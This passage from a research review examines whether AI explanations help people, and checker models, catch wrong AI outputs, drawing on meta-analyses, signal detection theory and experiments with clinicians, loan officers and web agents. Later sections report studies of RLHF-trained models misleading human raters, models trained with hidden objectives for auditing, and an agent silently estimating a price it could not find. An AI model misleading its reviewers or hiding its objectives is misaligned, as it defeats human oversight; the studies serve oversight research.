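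Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did report them separately, and their results partly resemble the bank's. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable. Everyone saw verdicts from a language model, GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings, as judged by three independent car experts. Half the participants also saw the model's written explanations. This group accepted 74.6% of the right verdicts, compared with 69.9% in the other group, and overturned 37.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 40.0%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the explanations may not have affected error catching at all. Overall accuracy was about 3 points higher with explanations, which just met the preregistered criterion. Explanations improved decisions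 in this experiment, but there was no sign that seeing them helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the verdicts themselves helped. Every group did worse than the AI. The best group got 66.9% right, while accepting every verdict would have given 75%. Participants overturned wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones (about 39% against 28%), but three quarters of the verdicts were right, so more than two thirds of the overrides were mistakes.

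Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether or not these two judgements agreed. Even so, people accepted the overall verdict more often when they saw agreement, while seeing disagreement did not affect their decisions. Trusting two sources that agree is usually sensible. Participants could not have known that it would not help here, and reviewers of real systems often can't tell whether it will.

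The pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is not universal. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people also followed the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. This result is from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%, while the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy was still well below the AI's past accuracy of about 76%, which they knew, so they were not using a lot of good advice.

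### The average effect across experiments

The best evidence on the typical effect of explanations comes from meta-analyses, because single experiments in this field are small and their tasks differ. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study used tasks with right and wrong answers and assigned different people to different conditions.

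Haag expresses each result in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples (Hedges' *g*). With the bank's standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 10 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and AI output vs no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explanations and AI output vs AI output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
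| – only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – only feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – only example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – only counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

At the bank, an effect of 0.52 would mean about 10 more correct decisions in 100, and an effect of 0.09 would mean about two. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations scores higher than about 54% of the people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group. Most studies in the field are far smaller, so it isn't surprising that they disagree about whether explanations help.

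The bank's gain of 2.4 points corresponds to an effect of 0.12, slightly larger than Haag's average. With a real effect of this size, reviewers could be catching far fewer errors or more of them. Haag's analysis doesn't show which, because it covers only overall accuracy.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard tool from medical research to rate each study's risk of bias, based on, for example, whether the researchers randomised participants properly, excluded people afterwards or reported results selectively. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, so the last figure is uncertain, but the trend is what one would expect if weak methods inflate results. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero. Haag was also fairly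 lenient, and rated a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but that is a bit strong because the interval for counterfactual explanations runs from moderate harm to moderate benefit. A safer conclusion is that no type has shown a clear advantage.

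An earlier meta-analysis reached nearly the same result with much less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, covered nine articles and estimated the effect of adding explanations at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The average effect is close to zero, but particular explanations could help or hurt a good deal on particular tasks. Haag also found real variation between studies, though most of it came from five results.

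Haag included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so these averages provide little evidence about the written reasons that language models now give, which is the kind of explanation Mishra and colleagues tested.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two working alone. They combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This agrees with Haag's result, but the evidence is weaker because it mostly compares experiments with explanations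 to different experiments without them.

What did matter was who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

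| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This fits the theoretical result of Chen, Feng and colleagues from the first section, that explanations derived from the model can't help a person understand the model's errors unless she has some knowledge of her own. It is also a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff, which is where people's corrections did the most harm on average.

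Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people almost no chance to learn. They coded the same 74 studies for features that help or hinder learning. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning that participants were never told which decisions had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback.

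In results with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did somewhat better (0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how much to rely on the AI.

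This is plausible. An officer who sees that the AI is usually wrong when it cites "irregular income" for self-employed applicants can learn to treat that reason as a warning, which she could learn only by seeing both the explanation and the outcome. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results had both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues still saw the same pattern after checking the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but unrecorded features could explain it.

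The idea would also be hard to apply to lending. Berger and colleagues note that slow or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A loan can take years to go bad, and rejected applicants like the baker provide no feedback. A bank could give its officers quick feedback on old cases in training, but they would learn only about applicants the bank had chosen to lend to.

### Why explanations add so little

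Fok and Weld think explanations often fail to help because most of them don't let people check the answer. Their best example is a maze. An AI says there is a way from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can trust the AI blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, which is easier than finding a route herself. Even an AI that is worse at mazes than she is could help her, because she would need to solve only the mazes where its route fails.

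Checking a route can show that the maze has a solution, but not that it has none. A route that crosses a wall is invalid, though another might work. If the AI's answer is that the maze has no solution, there is no route to check.

Feature attributions, which most studies use, describe how the model reached its verdict and usually don't give the officer a way to check whether it is right. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for decisions on individual cases. Even if an explanation accurately reported that the model weighed irregular income heavily, the officer still wouldn't know whether the baker can repay. By contrast, she can check an explanation such as "the application gives an income of 2,400 a month, but the bank statements show 3,100" against the documents. This helps her judge the verdict only if a right verdict means one that fits the file and the bank's policy,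 since no explanation can confirm a prediction of repayment when she makes the decision.

In Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments, explanations clearly produced complementary performance in only five, and all five used explanations that people could check, such as highlighted routes through mazes or reasons given for answers to factual questions. In three others, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld developed their theory to make sense of these same experiments, so a stronger test would be to classify new tasks as checkable or not before running the experiments.

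Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who ran one of the maze studies, put more weight on effort. They argue that people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain from it, and that accepting the AI's answer often takes the least effort. Suppose an officer needs 10 minutes to check a verdict thoroughly, and one verdict in five is wrong. She spends 50 minutes for each error she catches. If the explanation reduces checking to 2 minutes, she spends 10 minutes per error, and checking may become worthwhile. If the explanation is long and needs checking too, the time per error goes up. This account overlaps with Fok and Weld's, but it also implies that people will check more when they have more to lose from errors. The car buyers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* received the same payment however many prices they judged correctly, so they had little reason to work hard.

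Buçinca and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem starts earlier, because people may not think about the explanation at all. They may take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think, for instance by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues summarise the research as showing that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

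These accounts imply different remedies for a bank. If officers can't check the verdicts, the bank needs explanations that point to evidence in the file. If checking takes too long, it should make checking faster or reward officers for the errors they catch. If officers don't engage, it should change the order in which they see information. All three problems could exist at once, and a bonus for catching errors would do little good if the explanation contained nothing to check.

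Getting people to look at an explanation doesn't seem to be enough. Participants had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on from the car listings, but explanations still did not help them catch wrong verdicts. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that let people request explanations when they wanted them and found no significant reduction in overreliance for any type of explanation. Neither design forced anyone to think, so Buçinca and colleagues could reply that neither really tested their remedy.

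Cau and Spano's own results don't fit easily with a simple version of the engagement account. They re-analysed data from two earlier experiments, on loan approval and on hiring, and split participants by how much they said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, feature attributions, compared with summaries of the model's general rules, seemed to make the less reflective participants less likely to copy the AI and the more reflective participants more likely to copy it. Perhaps people who think hard about an explanation are better at finding reasons to believe it. But the result rests on 133 decisions and only just reached significance (p = .041), and the copying rates in the text (11% to 28%) are far below those that the paper's statistical model implies (roughly 60% to 80%). The analysis also had no AI-only group, so it can't show that either kind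 of explanation is better than none.

### When the explanation is wrong

An AI can give a bad explanation for a right answer or a good-looking explanation for a wrong one. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of right or wrong answers and good or bad explanations with 136 people, most of whom had some knowledge of birds. Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation, which was either a sentence describing the bird or three photographs of supposedly similar birds.

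Participants answered twice, so the researchers could see when the AI changed their minds. They used two measures, which the bank could apply to its officers. Suppose an officer working alone gets 70 of 100 loan cases right.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases she got wrong at first and the AI got right. If there are 20 of these and she switches to the AI's answer in 15, her score is 0.75.
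- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases she got right at first and the AI got wrong. If there are 10 of these and she sticks to her own answer in 4, her score is 0.40.

In the remaining 70 cases, she and the AI agree, and they are right in 60 and wrong in 10. If she keeps her answer whenever they agree, she makes 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 correct decisions. Scores of 1 on both measures would give her 90, the most she could achieve just by choosing between her own answer and the AI's. To find the other 10 errors, she would have to doubt answers she had reached independently.

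Spitzer and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong species. For example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three "similar" birds it showed belonged to three other species, so the explanation counted as incorrect. An explanation that is correct in this sense need not be faithful.

When the AI named the wrong species, participants with more knowledge of birds did worse if the photographic explanation was "correct", meaning that its three photographs matched the AI's answer. They kept their own right answer 29% of the time when the photographs matched and 57% of the time when they did not. Matching photographs made the wrong answer look well supported, while mismatched ones made people suspect a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three photographs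 showed Tennessee warblers, so the "incorrect" explanation revealed the right answer. When the AI was right, mismatched photographs made people less likely to follow its advice. Written explanations made much less difference.

Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with the AI's answer alone. It does suggest that making explanations consistent with the verdict can make errors harder to catch. For example, if the AI rejects the baker because of a mistyped income, an explanation that cites low income fits the verdict, but it will help the officer catch the mistake only if she checks the original figure.

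### Better decisions without a better grasp of the AI

Explanations can also improve decisions without teaching people anything about the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with professionals. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of flats. In the other, 200 people working in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, whose predictions they did not see until the end. Beforehand, a randomly chosen half of them studied charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information, along with three examples.

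Participants who had seen the charts handed over more cases and chose better which ones to hand over. The researchers attributed this to participants judging their own ability more accurately. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer might notice that the AI relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new customer, realise that she has been ignoring this, and leave new customers to the AI. The researchers found no change in how well participants understood the AI or in how they approached the task.

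Handing a case over is nearly the opposite of reviewing it, because the person gives up the decision before seeing the answer. These experiments therefore don't show that the charts would help an officer catch a wrong verdict. They are evidence against treating better decisions as proof that people understood the system better, since people's decisions improved without any improvement in their understanding.

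## Do explanations help reviewers find wrong outputs?

In the invented bank example, officers with explanations made more correct decisions but caught only 2 of the 20 wrong verdicts, compared with 6 without explanations. Either they had become worse at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, or they had become more willing to accept whatever the model decided. Accuracy alone can't show which. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, measures the two separately.

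Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they propose studying it with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, a person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so a researcher who wants to measure how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Experimenters have started to apply the theory to people who check AI outputs. For example, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments on how the presentation of information affects people who confirm or reject what an AI has extracted.

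### Sensitivity and response bias

When an officer overturns a wrong verdict, she scores a hit. When she overturns a right one, she raises a false alarm. The theory supposes that every verdict gives her an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong verdicts sits further up the scale than the curve for right ones. She overturns a verdict when her impression passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and response bias, written c, is how far her cutoff lies from the midpoint between them. Researchers estimate both from the two rates:

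d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the reviewer overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often, so her overrides carry no information about which verdicts are wrong. A positive c means she leans towards accepting verdicts, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them.

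| Bank example | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.52 | −1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Response bias, c | 0.90 | 1.67 |

Sensitivity hardly changed. The theory predicts that an officer shown one right verdict and one wrong one would pick out the wrong one about 70% of the time, with or without explanations. But the cutoff rose, so officers with explanations needed much stronger signs of trouble before they would overturn a verdict.

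Whether that is bad depends on what each mistake costs. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[(share right × cost of a needless override) / (share wrong × cost of a missed error)]

If both mistakes are equally bad and 80% of verdicts are right, c* is ln(4)/0.76, or about 1.8. The explanations moved the officers towards that value, which is why their accuracy rose. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, c* is about −1.2, and the explanations moved the officers away from it. But the bank couldn't fix this by telling them to be more suspicious. At a cutoff of −1.2, officers with this sensitivity would overturn about 94% of the wrong verdicts and 80% of the right ones, so the bank might as well not use the model. To catch more errors without more needless overrides, the officers would need a higher d′.

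The same formulas apply to the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. The value of d′ was about 0.27 without written explanations and about 0.35 with them, and c was about 0.39 without them and about 0.49 with them. These values are rough because they pool all the participants. The gain in d′ is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.1 if the decisions are treated as independent. In both groups, people could barely tell good verdicts from bad.

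To measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. Some collect a model's natural mistakes, while others plant errors. Planting errors lets researchers choose the type of error and guarantee that the reviewer has the information needed to catch it.

### Transparent models and odd apartments

The best-known experiments with planted errors tested whether people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for four preregistered experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some saw the model's formula (a "clear" model) while others saw a black box. The model used either two facts about each apartment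 or eight. The two-fact version was simple arithmetic, adding a set amount for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

The researchers used that last figure to make the model produce an error. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it didn't account for the ratio between the two.

People with the clear two-fact model were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, they followed it about as closely as people with the eight-fact black box did. On the odd apartment, though, people with clear models corrected the price less than people with black boxes, and their own estimates were worse. The test statistics suggest a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels. If people had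 simply trusted the clear models more, they would have followed them more closely on ordinary apartments too, so this looks more like a loss of sensitivity to errors.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula might distract people from the apartment itself, or that the order of the questions in the first two experiments mattered. Those experiments had asked people to predict the model's price before giving their own, so people who understood the model well may have anchored on its inflated price. The fourth experiment dropped the prediction step and showed half the participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the gap returned, at a little over a third of a standard deviation, so anchoring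 on one's own prediction can't fully explain it. With the message, there was no significant gap.

The warning message appeared only on the two apartments that the model got badly wrong. A real warning system would also flag unusual cases that the model got right, and people might start to doubt those too. The experiment therefore can't show how much such a system would improve people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

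### Clinicians, heatmaps and hidden cues

In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

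Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

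The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault. For patients over 80, the biased model's heatmap could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But the heatmap showed only a bright patch, not that the model was using the patient's age, so clinicians had to work out what the patch marked, realise that it was irrelevant and then decide to distrust the prediction. Jabbour gives a similar reason, that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

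A smaller experiment suggests that heatmaps add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans three times, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap too. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The last gain, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons always followed the same order, familiarity with the scans could account for some of either gain.

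Explanations such as heatmaps may fail even when a reviewer is looking for a fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested three families of explanation on image classifiers trained to rely on cues unrelated to the task. The explanations were poor at revealing this reliance when the person using them did not know in advance which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model was not using, and a careful reviewer would have no way of knowing that this was a false alarm.

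### Checking an agent's work

Wrong outputs are harder to spot when they come at the end of a long chain of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology firm, and the errors were ones the agent had made itself.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work in the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed the estimate.

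The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. On wrong outputs, participants judged correctly 9 out of 23 times with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. On right outputs, they judged correctly 11, 10 and 12 out of 12 times, respectively. Participants using the specification therefore caught more errors without raising more false alarms, as they would if it increased their sensitivity. But each display was used with a different set of three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

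For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one, and half the outputs in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

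| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs confirmed | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found the same number of wrong outputs with either display, and the small gain in accuracy (g = 0.18) came entirely from two fewer false alarms. They were faster when they found an error (g = −0.65), but the speed-up across all tasks was smaller (g = −0.29). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer (g = 0.85).

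With only twelve participants, the study can't settle much. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers everything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it is consistent with no speed-up, and the one for confidence only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). With 24 wrong outputs per display, the margin of error on the difference in errors caught is roughly 28 percentage points either way, even if the judgements are treated as independent. The speed and confidence figures also compare only the errors that people found, or only those they missed. These may have involved different people and tasks under the two displays, which random ordering can't correct for. Many participants also had time to redo the task in a browser, which may have narrowed any difference between the displays.

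The rise in confidence still deserves attention because the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account. If the record wrongly stated that a requirement had been met, the new display showed the same tick as it did for a correct step.

### When the reviewer is also a model

Many organisations now have a second language model check the first, partly because people can't keep up. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as checkers on 19 tasks with planted errors. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or violated exactly one, such as the budget. The checkers could always see the customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its own work, from nothing to eight steps, one of which was a false claim to have rechecked the criterion that the restaurant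 violated.

The researchers wondered whether such explanations would make the reviewing models more likely to accept flawed recommendations. The models rejected 99.3% of them when given no explanation and 100% when given the most elaborate one. In 98% of these cases they named the criterion that was violated, so they weren't rejecting at random. But longer explanations also led some models to reject more good recommendations. The most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

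Part of the problem was that the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, so a model might be unable to connect a complaint about prices with the recommended restaurant. Adding the names sharply reduced false alarms. The remaining ones still increased with the length of the account, but almost entirely in the three open-weight models. They barely increased in the two Anthropic models, which the researchers class as frontier models.

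*Beyond Accuracy* treats this as a change in the cutoff, with detection intact, but the formulas make that less clear-cut. If a reviewer rejected 99% of flawed work throughout while its false alarms rose from 58% to 96%, its d′ would fall from 2.1 to 0.6. However, when the hit rate is this close to 100%, a tiny change in it moves d′ a long way, so the experiment can't cleanly separate a change in the cutoff from a loss of detection. Separating them would require errors that are harder to find.

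These models became more suspicious, unlike the bank's officers, who became more accepting. This may be partly because the researchers told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how a loan officer would react to a long explanation, because people and models responded so differently to explanations in Hong and Roth's prediction experiments.

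### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

People seem more vulnerable to a fluent case for a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards a model for outputs people rate highly. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions, or its programs, were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. After it, participants accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

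Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. If raters reward answers that look right, training will favour such answers even when they are wrong. The experiment compared models before and after training, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding an explanation to a fixed answer. It does show that the quality of an argument can become a less reliable guide to the quality of the answer. The 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations from the previous section is consistent with this, since much of the extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong.

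This removes a useful shortcut for reviewers. When a junior colleague's justification is muddled, the work behind it often is too. An officer who applies the same rule to a language model's reasons for rejecting the baker may be relying on a sign that training has partly erased.

### Searching for a behaviour that researchers trained in

Another type of planted error is a habit that researchers deliberately train into a model for investigators to discover. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such an exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers trained a model to pursue whatever the automated scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems were flawed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training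 data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The successful teams used tools that read the model's internal activity, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour. Four teams and one model are too few to show which of these methods led to their success.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a larger comparison, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to the user. An AI agent investigated the models using different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and studied its replies. Some tools that performed well when tested alone did not help the agent much. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found in the prediction experiments that none of three such tools improved on the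 transcript alone.

These investigators had far more time and access than a reviewer who must approve one output. They were also looking for a general tendency, which may not have affected a particular answer. An officer who knew that the bank's model tended to penalise the self-employed would still need to find out whether this tendency had determined the outcome of the baker's case.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

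None of these experiments gives clear evidence that heatmaps, visible formulas or fluent reasons make people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The best evidence is for the checkable explanations in Fok and Weld's survey, but those experiments measured complementary performance, so they support a gain in sensitivity only indirectly. The specification display and the unusual-apartment message also point people to something they can check, but the way researchers tested each one leaves open other causes for the results.

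A little probability theory shows why checking matters. Before she reads the explanation, an officer should think that the odds of a wrong verdict are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Reading it should change those odds by a factor known as the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this explanation if the verdict is wrong / chance of seeing it if the verdict is right)

If equally convincing reasons accompany right and wrong verdicts, the ratio is 1 and the odds of an error stay at 1 to 4. The explanation may still make her more willing to accept the verdict, but it gives her no grounds for doing so. Now suppose the explanation cites the income figure that the model used, and she compares it with the bank statements. In this invented example, the two disagree in half of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the right ones. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 25, raising the chance of an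 error from 20% to 86%. A match lowers it from 20% to about 11%.

An explanation raises sensitivity only if it looks different when the output is wrong and the reviewer can recognise the difference in the time she has. The failures above have different causes. The apartment formula was the same for every apartment, so people learned nothing new about a particular case from it unless they worked through the sum with that apartment's oddities in mind. The agent's ticks were copied from its own account, so they often looked the same whether or not the step was sound. The clinicians' heatmaps did differ in an informative way, but few clinicians could have been expected to interpret the difference.

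Even an explanation that reviewers can check helps them check only what it mentions. One participant in the Microsoft studies said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent's search was complete. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and residency affects the ticket price. Two of the twelve participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

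## Does a high score or a confident answer show understanding?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose a teacher tests spelling by reading words aloud and counting how many each pupil spells correctly. This tests hearing as well as spelling, so a pupil who spells well but hears badly will fail. If she instead prints four versions of each word and asks pupils to tick the right one, some pupils who could not have spelled the words themselves will pass. Both tests still provide some evidence about spelling, but how much depends on whether she can rule out other reasons for a high or low mark.

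Researchers who test whether people understand AI outputs have the same problem, and they mean different things by "understand". Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured understanding through people's behaviour. Every measure they found concerned the correct verdict, the model's verdict or whether the model had erred. The review left out people's ratings of their own understanding, which are very common and easier to collect than behavioural data.

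### Asking people whether they understand

A typical rating question presents a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" and asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. One widely known set of questions is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2018. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, note that Hoffman and colleagues checked nine questions with a content validity ratio. In this procedure, a panel of experts votes on whether each question is essential, and the ratio is

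(votes for "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

If 9 of 12 experts call a question essential, its content validity ratio is (9 − 6) / 6 = 0.5. A high ratio shows that experts think the question belongs on a satisfaction scale. It can't show that satisfied people understand the system, because the procedure doesn't compare anyone's answers with their results on a test of understanding. Shymanski and colleagues also adapted the questions for their study, so a check of the original wording doesn't validate their version.

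People often misjudge how well they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic demonstration, by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. They gave lower ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

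*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people replace a hard question with an easier one. A loan officer who is asked whether she understands the lending model may be answering whether she knows how to use the screen. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people who can name a system's parts also tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A feature attribution gives the officer a list of parts.

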